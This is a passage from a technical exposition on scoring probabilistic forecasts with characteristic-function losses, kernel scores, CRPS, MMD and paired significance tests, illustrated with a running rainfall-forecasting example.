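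Feuerverger and Mureika also proved that √n(φ̂ − φ) approaches a normal random process, and suggested using φ̂ to test whether a distribution is symmetric about zero. Such a distribution has a real φ, so a large imaginary part in φ̂ is evidence against symmetry. The normal approximation can fail when the tails are extremely heavy. Csörgő (1981), in *Limit Behaviour of the Empirical Characteristic Function*, found that it fails for some distributions with low logarithmic moments. Their tails are far heavier than those of the Cauchy distribution, for which the average of any power of log |X| is finite.

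### Smoothing the estimate

One remedy is to set φ̂(t) to zero beyond Tₙ. For a distribution with a density, this makes the error small everywhere, since the true φ(t) is close to zero beyond Tₙ. Lebedeva and Ushakov object that the result is never a characteristic function, so they instead multiply φ̂(t) by ϕ(ht), where ϕ is the characteristic function of some distribution with a density and h is a small number. This is the same as adding a little noise to each outcome, so the result is always a characteristic function. They prove that the largest error over the whole line tends to zero exactly when h and log(1/h)/n both do.

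Rainfall data need a further adjustment, because smoothing would spread the probability of a dry day over nearby values. For mixtures of a discrete distribution and a density, Lebedeva and Ushakov smooth only the values that occur once. If rainfall readings were unrounded, the repeated zeros would stay at zero and the wet days would get a smooth density. But a gauge that rounds to tenths would make most amounts repeat too, so the method would treat them as discrete.

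The accuracy lost to a cutoff again depends on how quickly φ shrinks. Suppose the editor estimates a density by integrating φ̂(t) from −T to T. Raising T recovers more of the true φ but adds more noise, and the best T is close to where |φ(t)| falls to 1/√n. For a year of standard normal outcomes, the best T is 2.4 and the expected integrated squared error is 0.0015, about 0.5% of the integral of the squared density. For exponential outcomes with mean 1, the density's jump at zero raises the best T to 19 and the error to 0.032, or 6% of the integral.

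### Which steps work for which distributions

The log loss depends only on the forecast density at the outcome. Rebuilding that density from moments requires Cramér's condition, so that the moment series determines φ, and then a convergent integral over t. The lognormal fails Cramér's condition although its integral converges, while the uniform satisfies the condition but has an integral that does not converge. The table omits recovery of the cumulative distribution function from φ because that step always works.

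| Distribution | Where the moment series gives φ(t) | Do all moments identify it? | Does the density integral converge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | every t | yes | yes |
| Uniform on [−1, 1] | every t | yes | only as a limit, with the wrong value at ±1 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | \|t\| < 1, then by continuation | yes | only as a limit, with the wrong value at 0 |
| 40% dry, otherwise exponential with mean 5 | \|t\| < 0.2, then by continuation | yes | no, and there is no density |
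| Square of an exponential variable | only t = 0 | yes | only as a limit, and not at 0 |
| Lognormal | only t = 0 | no | yes |
| Cauchy | nowhere, as it has no moments | no | yes |

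## Building a proper loss from characteristic functions

To compare Ada's and Ben's characteristic functions with the gauge readings, the editor never has to turn them back into densities. The target for one reading y is exp(ity), the characteristic function of a distribution that puts all its probability on y. The loss adds up the squared distances between the forecast's characteristic function φ_P(t) and this target over all frequencies t:

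L(P, y) = ∫ |exp(ity) − φ_P(t)|² w(t) dt.

The weight w(t) is never negative, takes the same value at t and −t, and sets how much each frequency counts.

### The loss gap

At a fixed t, exp(itY) is a random point on the unit circle whose average is φ_Q(t). Expanding the square, as for the squared error of a mean, gives

E|exp(itY) − φ_P(t)|² = |φ_Q(t) − φ_P(t)|² + 1 − |φ_Q(t)|².

Only the first term on the right depends on the forecast. Multiplying by w(t) and integrating shows that the loss gap is

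∫ |φ_Q(t) − φ_P(t)|² w(t) dt,

and that the entropy is ∫ (1 − |φ_Q(t)|²) w(t) dt. The gap is never negative, so the loss is proper whenever the entropy is finite.

If the weight w has a finite total, the loss does not require outcomes or forecasts to have finite moments. The distance between exp(ity) and φ_P(t) is at most 2, so the loss never exceeds four times the total weight. For example, when outcomes follow the Cauchy distribution, every forecast has infinite expected CRPS. With the standard normal density as w, the true forecast has an expected loss of 0.664, and a standard normal forecast has an expected loss 0.043 higher.

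### Which frequencies the weight must cover

Characteristic functions are continuous, so if φ_P and φ_Q differ at one frequency, they differ on a short interval around it. If the weight has positive mass on every interval, the gap is therefore positive and the loss is strictly proper.

A weight confined to [−1, 1] fails, because it gives the same loss to the two distributions described earlier whose characteristic functions agree there.

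Leaving out a narrow band further from zero also fails. Take the Cauchy density and add a small multiple of

cos(t₀x) × (1 − cos(εx))/x², with 0 < ε < t₀.

The Fourier transform of this function is zero except within ε of t₀ and −t₀. The function has zero total area and shrinks like 1/x², as the Cauchy density does, so adding a small enough multiple of it to the Cauchy density gives another probability density. The new distribution differs from the Cauchy only at frequencies in those two bands. Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues (2009) prove in *Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures* that, for weights with a finite total, the loss separates all distributions if and only if the weight reaches every frequency range.

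Restrictions on the outcomes can relax this condition. For outcomes that cannot be negative, such as rainfall, positive weight on any one interval is enough, by the earlier uniqueness result. For angles, such as wind directions, only whole-number frequencies matter, but the weight must be positive at every nonzero one.

### CRPS is a loss of this kind

Parseval's theorem says that the integral of a squared function equals the integral of its squared Fourier transform, divided by 2π. CRPS is the integral of D(x)², where D(x) = F(x) − 1{y ≤ x}. When the forecast has a finite mean, D shrinks fast enough at both ends to allow integration by parts:

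∫ exp(itx) D(x) dx = [exp(ity) − φ_P(t)]/(it).

Applying Parseval's theorem to D then gives

CRPS = ∫ |exp(ity) − φ_P(t)|² × 1/(2πt²) dt.

CRPS is therefore the characteristic-function loss with weight 1/(2πt²). As a check, if the forecast puts all its probability on m, the squared difference is |exp(ity) − exp(itm)|² = 2 − 2cos(t(y − m)), and its weighted integral over t is the absolute error |y − m|.

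The weight is infinite at t = 0, so CRPS needs a finite mean. With a finite mean, φ_P(t) is close to 1 + it × mean near zero, so the squared difference shrinks like t² and offsets the weight. The weight also falls as t grows, so rapid oscillations in the density have little effect on CRPS.

### Kernel scores

The same loss has a second form that uses only distances between values. For each t,

|exp(ity) − φ_P(t)|² = E|exp(itX) − exp(ity)|² − ½ E|exp(itX) − exp(itX′)|²,

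where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The second term is the self-distance correction that turned the average absolute error into CRPS. Integrating over t gives

L(P, y) = E[d(X, y)] − ½ E[d(X, X′)],

with d(x, y) = 2 ∫ [1 − cos(t(x − y))] w(t) dt.

Statisticians call a loss of this form a kernel score. The editor can estimate it from draws without calculating any characteristic function. Each weight corresponds to a distance d, and the table gives the most common pairs.

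| Loss | Distance d(x, y) | Weight w(t) | Forecast and outcomes need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score, 0 < β < 2 | \|x − y\|^β | constant × \|t\|^(−1−β) | a finite average of \|x\|^β |
| CRPS (β = 1) | \|x − y\| | 1/(2πt²) | a finite mean |
| Gaussian kernel, width s | 2 − 2 exp(−(x − y)²/(2s²)) | s exp(−s²t²/2)/√(2π) | nothing |
| Laplace kernel, width s | 2 − 2 exp(−\|x − y\|/s) | s/(π(1 + s²t²)) | nothing |

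With a Gaussian kernel of width 5 millimetres, Tuesday's reading of 12 gives Ada a loss of 0.97 and Ben a loss of 0.71. Ben's loss is also lower under CRPS.

The energy score, introduced by Gneiting and Raftery, also applies to several quantities at once. With d quantities, the distance is the ordinary length of the difference between two vectors, raised to the power β, and the weight is proportional to |t|^−(d+β). A smaller β allows heavier tails. For Cauchy outcomes and β = ½, a forecaster who states a Cauchy distribution with its width multiplied by c has the expected loss

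√(2(1 + c)) − √c.

It is lowest at the truth, c = 1, where it equals 1. Halving or doubling the width raises it to 1.02 or 1.04.

Waghmare and Ziegel prove that this list of weights covers nearly everything. Their theorem concerns kernel scores that stay the same when the forecast and the outcome move by the same amount. Every such score for a single quantity equals

b(y − μ)² + ∫ |exp(ity) − φ_P(t)|² dν(t),

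where μ is the forecast mean, b is at least zero, and ν distributes weight over the nonzero frequencies, possibly with lumps at single values. The total of min(1, t²) under ν must be finite. The proof uses the Lévy-Khinchin theorem from probability theory.

CRPS is the only one of these scores, up to a constant factor, that scales in proportion to the unit of measurement. A Gaussian kernel has a fixed width s, and changing s can reverse a ranking. Suppose the truth is N(0, 1), one forecaster predicts a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, and another predicts one with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. With s = 0.3 their gaps are 0.024 and 0.080, so the first forecaster scores better. With s = 3 the gaps are 0.020 and 0.004, so the second does. Switching from millimetres to inches without adjusting s has the same effect as widening the kernel about 25 times.

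The log loss is not a kernel score. The integrated squared loss is a limiting case, with the constant weight 1/(2π). Expanding the square gives

|exp(ity) − φ_P(t)|² = 1 − 2 Re[exp(−ity)φ_P(t)] + |φ_P(t)|².

The first term has an infinite integral but is the same for every forecaster, so the editor can drop it. When the density formula converges, the other two terms integrate to −2p(y) + ∫ p(x)² dx. Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove a matching result for the gap, which approaches the integrated squared difference between the densities as a kernel narrows while its area stays at 1.

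### Maximum mean discrepancy and energy distance

The gap of a kernel score limits how wrong a forecast can be about expected payoffs. Let f(x) be the amount someone receives if the outcome is x, and suppose f is smooth and bounded. Integrating by parts and applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

|E f(X) − E f(Y)| = |∫ f′(x) (F(x) − G(x)) dx| ≤ √(∫ f′(x)² dx) × √(∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx),

where X has cumulative distribution function F and Y has G. The last factor is the square root of the CRPS gap. Payoffs whose slope is proportional to F − G attain the bound, so the square root of the gap is the largest possible difference in expected payoff when ∫ f′² is at most 1.

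Suppose a contract pays 1 euro for each millimetre of rain between 10 and 20. Its average payout is 0.59 euros under Ada's forecast and 0.41 euros under Ben's. The CRPS gap between the two forecasts is 0.131 millimetres and ∫ f′² is 10, so the average payouts can differ by at most √(10 × 0.131) ≈ 1.15 euros.

Machine-learning researchers call such a largest difference a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). A kernel k(x, y) defines both a class of functions and a measure of their size, and the MMD is the largest difference in averages over functions of size at most 1. Its square is

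E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 E k(X, Y).

For the Gaussian and Laplace kernels this is exactly the gap ∫ |φ_P − φ_Q|² w dt. Waghmare and Ziegel note that MMD began as a statistic for testing whether two samples come from the same distribution. The energy distance, which statisticians developed separately for similar tests, is

2E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|,

or twice the CRPS gap.

In the MMD literature, a bounded kernel is called characteristic if the MMD is zero only for identical distributions. Steinwart and Ziegel (2017), in *Strictly proper kernel scores and characteristic kernels on compact spaces*, show that a bounded kernel is characteristic exactly when its kernel score is strictly proper. The proof is short because the squared MMD is a constant multiple of the loss gap. This equivalence lets forecasters use a decade of results on characteristic kernels.

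Waghmare and Ziegel add a partial converse. Under mild conditions, kernel scores are the only proper losses whose gap stays the same when the forecast and the truth are swapped. One condition is that the loss must allow forecasts that put all their probability on one value, which excludes the integrated squared loss.

### Kernels that compare only moments

Some popular kernels are not characteristic. The polynomial kernel (1 + xy)ʳ expands into a sum of terms xʲyʲ, so its squared MMD is

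Σ C(r, j) (mⱼ − m′ⱼ)²,

where mⱼ and m′ⱼ are the jth moments of the two distributions and C(r, j) is the binomial coefficient. This is the gap of the r-moment loss, with binomial weights. With r = 2 Ada and Ben tie, and no choice of r separates the lognormal from Heyde's density.

The energy score with exponent 2 uses even less of the forecast distribution, because its distance is (x − y)² and the score reduces to the squared error of the mean. As β approaches 2, the constant in front of the weight |t|^(−1−β) goes to zero, so the weight at each fixed nonzero frequency does too. Only the slope of φ at t = 0, which is i times the mean, still matters. This contribution is the term with b in Waghmare and Ziegel's theorem.

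A very wide Gaussian kernel behaves similarly, because 2 − 2 exp(−(x − y)²/(2s²)) is close to (x − y)²/s² when s is large. The loss remains strictly proper, but differences other than in the mean contribute very little to it. This is why the forecaster with the right mean and half the right standard deviation scored better under the kernel with s = 3.

### What the weighting costs

The oscillating density from the discussion of weak convergence shows how much a declining weight matters. Rescaled to [0, 2π], the density is (1 + cos(nx))/(2π), and the forecaster again predicts the uniform distribution.

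The log-loss gap is still 0.307 for every n. The CRPS gap is now 1/(4πn²), because stretching the outcomes by a factor of 2π multiplies CRPS by 2π.

| Gap of the uniform forecast | n = 1 | n = 10 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.307 | 0.307 | 0.307 |
| Integrated squared loss | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| CRPS | 0.080 | 0.00080 | 0.0000080 |
| Gaussian kernel, s = 1 | 0.096 | 0.0000054 | 0.0000000005 |

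The two characteristic functions differ most near t = n and t = −n, where the CRPS weight is 1/(2πn²) and the constant weight is 1/(2π). The CRPS gap is therefore the integrated squared gap divided by n². The Gaussian weight is far smaller still at high frequencies, but the gap under the Gaussian weight shrinks only like 1/n⁴ because the density stops abruptly at 0 and 2π, which leaves a small difference at low frequencies.

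The two forecasters' CRPS values on one day differ by a constant plus cos(ny)/(πn²), so the daily variation in this difference shrinks at the same rate as the gap. A small gap therefore does not by itself make the forecasts hard to tell apart. Whatever the value of n, the expected difference reaches twice its standard error after about 16 outcomes, compared with 12 under the log loss.

The low weight makes the forecasters hard to tell apart when something else adds noise. Suppose each forecaster submits 50 random draws instead of a formula, and the editor uses the fair version of CRPS. Sampling noise then gives the daily difference a standard deviation of about 0.27, whatever n is. At n = 10, the editor would need roughly 450,000 days of forecasts for the expected difference to reach twice its standard error. Sriperumbudur and colleagues warn of this problem for tests in which both distributions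 are known only through samples.

The weighting also changes which imperfect forecast scores best. Let n = 10 and add a forecaster who gets the oscillation right but tilts the density slightly towards the ends, stating (1 + cos 10x)(1 + 0.2 cos x)/(2π).

| Gap | Uniform forecast | Tilted forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.307 | 0.010 |
| Integrated squared loss | 0.080 | 0.005 |
| CRPS | 0.0008 | 0.0032 |

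CRPS prefers the forecaster who missed the oscillation entirely, and the log loss strongly prefers the other one. More data would not reconcile them.

### Is it a fault to give fine detail little weight?

Steinwart and Ziegel prove that for every bounded kernel, if there are infinitely many possible outcomes, some pairs of distributions are far apart in total variation but arbitrarily close in MMD. In the oscillating example, the total variation distance is 0.318 for every n, so the probabilities that the two distributions give to an event can differ by up to 0.318.

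However, only unusual events reveal the difference. For n = 100, the event would be that the outcome falls in any of about a hundred narrow strips. An ordinary range such as "between 2 and 3" has almost the same probability under both forecasts. The payoff bound likewise implies that only a payoff that rises and falls about a hundred times could exploit the difference.

Gneiting and Raftery describe a long-running disagreement about which parts of a forecast a score should reward. José Bernardo argued that only the probability a scientist gives to a small interval around the true value should count. Atmospheric scientists wanted a score that also gives credit for probability outside that interval but still close to the true value.

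For rainfall, the atmospheric scientists have the stronger argument. A gauge that reads in tenths of a millimetre cannot detect oscillations much finer than that, and they don't affect anyone's plans. A loss with little weight at high frequencies can also score ensembles and point masses, which have no density. But fine detail matters most when, for example, a physicist forecasts the energies at which an atom emits light. CRPS would then give a better score to a smooth forecast that is slightly better centred than to one that shows the separate lines.

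### Forecasts of several quantities at once

With several quantities, t is a vector with one frequency for each, and a weight can be zero along whole directions. For example, averaging CRPS over all locations uses only the vectors in which a single frequency is nonzero, so it compares the forecast for each location separately and gives no weight to how the locations vary together.

Suppose the temperatures in two towns are standard normal with correlation 0.9, and a forecaster states the right distribution for each town but treats the temperatures as independent. The CRPS averaged over the two towns has the same expected value for this forecast as for the true one. The energy score with β = 1 is strictly proper, so its expected value is higher for this forecast, but only by 0.036, which is 4% of the true forecast's expected loss of 0.827.

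Redhead, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Signature-Kernel Based Evaluation Metrics for Robust Probabilistic and Tail-Event Forecasting*, tested this on simulated time series. They made forecasts by removing either the correlation over time or the correlation between series from the true distribution, then divided each forecast's score by the true distribution's score.

| Score | No correlation over time | Series independent | Sudden jumps added |
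|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.07 |
| Energy score | 1.00 | 1.02 | 2.93 |
| Gaussian-kernel MMD | 1.33 | 1.33 | 16.67 |
| Signature-kernel MMD | 1.06 | 1.08 | 1.88 |

The signature kernel compares whole paths, including the order of events. The two MMD scores rise when correlations disappear, but the evidence is weak because the increases are similar in size to the standard deviations over five random seeds, which were 0.33 for the Gaussian kernel and about 0.05 for the signature kernel.

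The same problem arises on a much larger scale in weather models. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* compares versions of one global model trained with different losses. The first version used CRPS at each grid point, the second an energy score for the whole map, and the third an energy score for each point and its 16 nearest neighbours. The local energy score can miss dependence between distant places, so the third version's loss also included a tenth of the whole-map score to make it strictly proper.

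All three had similar forecast skill outside the tropics. In the tropics, the neighbourhood version was best and the whole-map version was slightly worse than the others. In a second set of experiments, both CRPS and the whole-map energy score poorly constrained small-scale variation in the forecast maps, even though the energy score is strictly proper.

Scoring different spatial scales explicitly helped. One method smoothed the maps over distances of about 100 to 800 kilometres and scored each range of scales separately. Another scored the maps' Fourier coefficients, which describe variation across the globe, whereas characteristic functions describe a probability distribution. The weight on each scale mattered at least as much as the method used to separate the scales. The experiments used small models at a resolution of about one degree, so the results may differ for larger models.

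### Training with a characteristic-function loss

*Markov Decision Processes of the Third Kind* (Bäuerle and Vasileiadis, 2026) uses a characteristic-function loss to train a decision-maker to make its total reward follow a chosen target distribution, such as an investor's preferred spread of returns, rather than to maximize its average. The method simulates rewards, estimates their characteristic function and adjusts a neural network to reduce ∫ |φ_target(t) − φ_reward(t)|² w(t) dt.

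Training provably converges to a stationary point, where small changes no longer improve the loss to first order, though better solutions may exist elsewhere. The proof requires w(t), |t|w(t) and t²w(t) to have finite integrals. A Gaussian weight meets these conditions, but the CRPS weight 1/(2πt²) does not, so the result does not cover CRPS.

Their introductory example also shows why a decision-maker may be unable to match a target's fine detail. The decision-maker chooses a position on a circle, and normal noise with variance σ² then shifts it. The noise multiplies the characteristic function at frequency k by exp(−σ²k²/2). To match the target, the distribution of chosen positions must offset this factor, which is impossible at high frequencies unless the target is very smooth.

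*Rethinking Data Selection as Distribution Matching on Semantic Manifolds* (2026) uses the distance to choose training data for language and image models. The method represents each example as a vector and searches for a small subset whose characteristic function matches that of the full dataset. It draws random frequencies from five normal distributions, the widest with 16 times the standard deviation of the narrowest. In a test with 9,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted examples, the low frequencies responded mainly to missing types of task and the high ones mainly to noise.

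On one image-and-text dataset, a model trained on 15% of the data scored 6% higher than one trained on all of it. This gain cannot be credited to the characteristic-function distance alone, because the method also filters examples by quality, and combining the two worked better than using either one separately.

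## Choosing a loss and running the comparison

The editor should choose a loss before computing any scores. Strictly proper losses can rank two wrong forecasts differently, as CRPS and the log loss did with the oscillating density. An editor who computes several losses first could end up choosing the one that puts a favourite ahead.

Waghmare and Ziegel, citing a 2020 paper by Andrew Patton, state that proper losses can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. The editor therefore needs to know which errors each loss penalises most.

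### When proper losses disagree

*Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* shows the problem in a simulation of 10,000 outcomes. Each outcome is a product's time to failure in months, the sum of three independent terms with means 3, 2 and 1. The forecasters know different terms in advance and state a distribution for the rest.

| Parts known | Stated distribution for the rest | CRPS | Log loss | Linear loss |
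|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two | correct | 0.495 | 0.992 | −0.502 |
| First two | mean half the true one | 0.576 | 1.290 | −0.670 |
| First only | correct | 0.949 | 1.858 | −0.186 |
| First two | mean three times the true one | 1.001 | 1.429 | −0.251 |
| None | correct | 1.374 | 2.275 | −0.122 |

CRPS and the log loss agree on the best forecaster but rank the forecasters in the third and fourth rows in opposite orders. The one in the third row knows less but describes the remaining uncertainty correctly, while the one in the fourth row knows more but greatly overestimates how long the last part will take. All the pairwise differences are statistically significant, so chance does not explain the reversal. The linear loss, which is improper, ranks an overconfident forecaster first.

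### Too wide or too narrow

Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025) show in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* that some of these disagreements are predictable. Suppose rainfall follows an exponential distribution with mean 5 millimetres. Two forecasters also state exponential distributions, one with mean 10 and the other with mean 2.5, so each is wrong by a factor of two.

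| Loss gap | Stated mean 10 | Stated mean 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.193 | 0.307 |
| Integrated squared loss | 0.017 | 0.033 |
| CRPS (millimetres) | 0.83 | 0.42 |

The forecaster who states too much rain scores better under the log loss and the integrated squared loss, and the one who states too little scores better under CRPS. The CRPS result follows from two properties of its gap. Swapping forecast and truth does not change the gap, so it is the same for stating 10 when the truth is 5 as for stating 5 when the truth is 10. Halving every amount halves the gap, because CRPS is in millimetres. Stating 2.5 when the truth is 5 therefore gives half the gap of stating 10 when the truth is 5.

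The same argument works for any distribution that a forecaster stretches or shrinks by a constant factor. CRPS always penalises stretching more than shrinking by the same factor. The integrated squared loss penalises shrinking more, because halving every amount doubles the densities and so doubles the gap.

The log-loss gap changes when the forecast and the truth are swapped, so this argument does not cover it. Whether the gap is larger for a forecast that is too wide or too narrow depends on the family of distributions. Buchweitz and colleagues prove that, when the width is wrong by the same factor, the gap is larger for the narrow forecast in the normal, exponential, Laplace, gamma and Weibull families. It is larger for the wide forecast in the inverse gamma family, and the two gaps are equal in the Cauchy family. In one sentence about a simulation, they write that the log loss favours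 narrow forecasts in the Laplace case, which contradicts their theorem. The theorem is right, since the Laplace gaps for a factor of two are again 0.193 for the wide forecast and 0.307 for the narrow one.

The effect appears in real rankings. Buchweitz and colleagues scored weekly forecasts of Covid-19 deaths in US states from April 2020 to March 2023 and ranked ten leading forecasters under both losses. The hub's own ensemble came first each time, but one forecaster ranked sixth under the log loss and second under CRPS, while another ranked fourth under the log loss and eighth under CRPS. On average, the four with the widest forecasts ranked two places higher under the log loss than under CRPS, and the four with the narrowest ranked 1.75 places higher under CRPS. The hub stores only quantiles, so the log-loss ranking depends partly on how the researchers converted them into densities.

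They also compared summer temperature extremes simulated by 30 climate models with observations, after matching the means. Where a model's spread was too wide by some factor, making it too narrow by the same factor lowered the average CRPS gap for all 30 models. Where the spread was too narrow, the reverse change lowered the average log-loss gap for all 30.

The asymmetry also affects how forecasters hedge. Suppose the outcome is normal with mean 0, and its standard deviation is equally likely to be 2 or ½. Under any proper loss, the best forecast is the equal mixture of the two distributions. A forecaster who has to state a single normal distribution does best with a standard deviation of 1.46 under the log loss, 1.15 under CRPS and 0.86 under the integrated squared loss. Buchweitz and colleagues study this kind of hedging for forecasters whose past data may not match the future.

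### Losses in training

The choice of loss also matters when training a forecasting model. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) studies neural networks that have been trained on many tables and can predict a missing column in a new one. Some of these networks output a full distribution, but common benchmarks mainly score the mean.

Their introductory example uses point forecasts of the curve sin x for x between −3 and 3. One forecast is always 0.1 too high. Another is exact, except that it is 2 too high for x between −0.2 and 0.2. For a point forecast the energy score is the error raised to the power β, so the average losses are 0.1^β and (0.4/6) × 2^β. These are equal at β ≈ 0.90. The second forecast has the lower average loss for smaller β, and the first does for larger β.

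The researchers then continued training one network, TabPFN, with different losses and tested each version on the datasets of *ScoringBench* (2026), their benchmark for distributional forecasts. Training on a given loss did not always produce the best result on that loss. A version trained with β = 0.5 was among the best for every β they tested. They suggest that the training budget and the network's capacity may contribute, but the experiments do not separate these causes. An editor therefore has no reason to require forecasters to train on the loss used for judging.

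### Other properties that guide the choice

**Zero density.** The log loss is infinite if the forecast gave the outcome zero density. If Ben states a uniform distribution between 0 and 10 millimetres and the gauge reads 12, his average log loss for the year is infinite, however good his other forecasts were. His CRPS for that day is 5.33. Buchweitz and colleagues report that supporters of this property believe it makes forecasters consider every possible event, while critics object that forecasters must invent tiny probabilities just to avoid an infinite loss.

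Ben can protect himself by giving 1% weight to a broad distribution, such as that of past rainfall. This raises his log loss by at most 0.01 on any day, and his loss can never exceed that of the broad distribution by more than 4.6. The editor should not add the 1% for him, because the expected loss would then be lowest when the adjusted forecast equals the truth, and Ben would have a reason to state a forecast other than the one he believes.

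CRPS gives more weight to days with more uncertain rainfall. If rainfall follows an exponential distribution and a forecaster states one with twice the true mean, the CRPS gap is 0.17 millimetres when the true mean is 1 millimetre, and 3.3 millimetres when it is 20. The log-loss gap is 0.19 in both cases. CRPS therefore suits an editor who cares most about storms. Waghmare and Ziegel mention a scaled version of CRPS, by David Bolin and Jonas Wallin, for cases where the extra weight is unwanted.

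**Several quantities.** Averaging CRPS over places or times checks each quantity only by itself, as the example of the two towns showed. Greenbury, Jersakova and colleagues (2026) make this point about neural networks that imitate physical simulations in *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems*. They judge the networks mainly by how often prediction intervals contain the true value, but they count this separately for each grid point, so their check has the same limitation.

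The variogram score, which Waghmare and Ziegel describe, compares differences between quantities. In its simplest form, for two towns with temperatures y₁ and y₂, it is

[(y₁ − y₂)² − E(X₁ − X₂)²]²,

where X₁ and X₂ are the forecast temperatures. For the two towns with correlation 0.9, the expected loss of the truth is 0.08, and that of the forecaster who treats them as independent is 3.32. Under the energy score the two differed by only 4%. But the variogram score is not strictly proper, since a forecaster who is 10 degrees too high in both towns gets the same loss as the truth. It works best alongside a loss that checks each town.

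### Held-out outcomes and a baseline

After choosing the loss, the editor must score both forecasters on the same outcomes, and neither forecast may depend on those outcomes. Ada and Ben meet this condition because they state their distributions the evening before. For a trained model, the editor must set aside outcomes not used in training. Gressmann and colleagues show that the average loss on such data is an unbiased estimate of the model's expected loss. The estimate applies to the model as trained, and retraining on other data could produce a better or worse model.

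Comparing Ada's forecasts with Ben's cannot show whether either forecaster is good. Gressmann and colleagues recommend adding an uninformed baseline, a forecast that ignores the features and gives the same distribution every day. The editor could use the distribution of rainfall in earlier years. Gressmann and colleagues prove that, for a strictly proper and strictly convex loss, some forecasting method beats the best uninformed baseline if and only if the features and the outcome are statistically dependent.

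They argue against a common alternative, which is to shuffle the features among the training cases, train the same model and treat its score as the result of guessing. Suppose the feature and the outcome are both 1 with probability 2/3 and both −1 with probability 1/3. A method could count how often each value occurs and match the most common feature value to the most common outcome. It would usually learn the correct rule even from shuffled data, because shuffling does not change the counts.

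### The paired difference and its standard error

For each day i the editor computes the difference between the two losses,

dᵢ = L(Aᵢ, yᵢ) − L(Bᵢ, yᵢ),

where Aᵢ and Bᵢ are Ada's and Ben's forecasts. A negative average favours Ada. If the days are independent, the standard error of the average is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of days. An average more than about two standard errors from zero is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Under the log loss, the sum of the differences is also the logarithm of the Bayes factor, which Bayesian statisticians use to compare models.

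Taking daily differences removes much of the noise, because a surprising reading raises both losses. In the two-peaked temperature example, the log losses of the true distribution and the competing normal distribution each have a standard deviation of about 0.55, but their difference has a standard deviation of only 0.26. About 180 days are therefore enough to separate the average losses by two standard errors. If the editor treated the two lists of losses as unrelated samples, the same separation would take about 1,600 days.

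Gressmann and colleagues also suggest the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which replaces the differences in loss with their ranks. Their printed algorithm applies the test to the predictions, evidently by mistake, instead of to the losses. The test is poorly suited to a proper loss, because properness concerns the average difference and ranking discards the size of large differences. Under the three-moment loss, Ada's forecast was better on average because of a few very wet days, but Ben's wrong forecast had the lower loss on 82% of days, so a signed-rank test could easily favour Ben.

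### Days that depend on one another

Weather patterns last for several days, so the differences are often correlated. Forecasts made several days ahead also overlap. The same unexpected storm can spoil three consecutive forecasts made three days ahead. The variance of the average difference is then approximately

(1/n) × (γ₀ + 2γ₁ + 2γ₂ + …),

where γₖ is the covariance between differences k days apart. If the correlation is 0.3 for consecutive days, 0.09 for days two apart and so on, the variance is 1.86 times as large as for independent days. The temperature comparison then needs about 340 days instead of 180.

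Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano built a widely used test on this idea. The editor has to estimate the covariances from the data and sum them only up to some number of days apart, because estimates for days far apart are mostly noise. The time-to-event paper uses a later version by Amanda Hering and Marc Genton.

The editor should also decide in advance when to stop. Checking every week and stopping as soon as the average passes two standard errors makes a false result much more likely than a single check does. Yo Joong Choe and Aaditya Ramdas have developed methods for comparisons that continue indefinitely.

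### Computing CRPS from forecast draws

Many forecasters supply a set of simulated values X₁, …, X_M instead of a formula. The fair estimate of CRPS is their average distance from the outcome, minus half the average distance between two different draws:

(1/M) Σ |Xᵢ − y| − (1/(2M(M − 1))) Σ |Xᵢ − Xⱼ|,

where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs with i ≠ j. If the draws are independent, the expected distance within each of these M(M − 1) pairs is E|X − X′|, so the estimate has no bias.

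For example, take four draws of 1, 3, 6 and 14 millimetres and a reading of 12. The average distance from the reading is 7, and the average distance between two different draws is also 7, so the estimate is 7 − 3.5 = 3.5. Comparing every pair takes about M² steps, but Waghmare and Ziegel give an equivalent formula for sorted draws X₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ X₍M₎, which takes about M log M:

(2/(M(M − 1))) Σ (X₍ⱼ₎ − y) [(M − 1) 1{y < X₍ⱼ₎} − j + 1].

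In the example, the four terms of the sum are 0, 9, 12 and 0. They add up to 21, and multiplying by 2/12 again gives 3.5.

The standard version, which includes each draw's zero distance from itself, gives 4.375. On average it exceeds the true CRPS by E|X − X′|/(2M), which penalises forecasters who submit fewer draws. If Ada submits 10 draws and Ben 50, the expected excess is 0.25 millimetres for Ada and 0.06 for Ben. The difference of 0.19 is larger than the CRPS gap of 0.131 between their distributions.

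Greenbury and colleagues write both versions as the average error minus λ times the sum of distances over all pairs of draws. The standard version has λ = 1/(2M²) and the fair one λ = 1/(2M(M − 1)). In between lies the "almost fair" version that some weather models use in training, with

λ = (M − 1 + α)/(2M²(M − 1)) for α between 0 and 1.

The fair estimate is unbiased but still noisy. If the two temperature forecasters each submit 50 independent draws a day, the expected difference in CRPS reaches two standard errors after roughly 9,000 days. This falls to roughly 800 days with 1,000 draws each and to 340 with exact formulas. The editor should ask for formulas or a great many draws.

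### Scoring only the extreme days

After a flood, people ask who predicted it. But scoring forecasters only on days when a disaster happened rewards those who always predict disaster. Lerch and colleagues named this problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015).

Suppose daily rainfall is exponential with mean 5 millimetres, and an alarmist forecaster predicts an exponential distribution with mean 15 millimetres every day. Rainfall exceeds 20 millimetres on about seven days a year, and it averages 25 millimetres on those days.

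| Expected log loss | True forecast | Alarmist |
|---|---|---|
| Days above 20 millimetres | 6.61 | 4.37 |
| All days | 2.61 | 3.04 |

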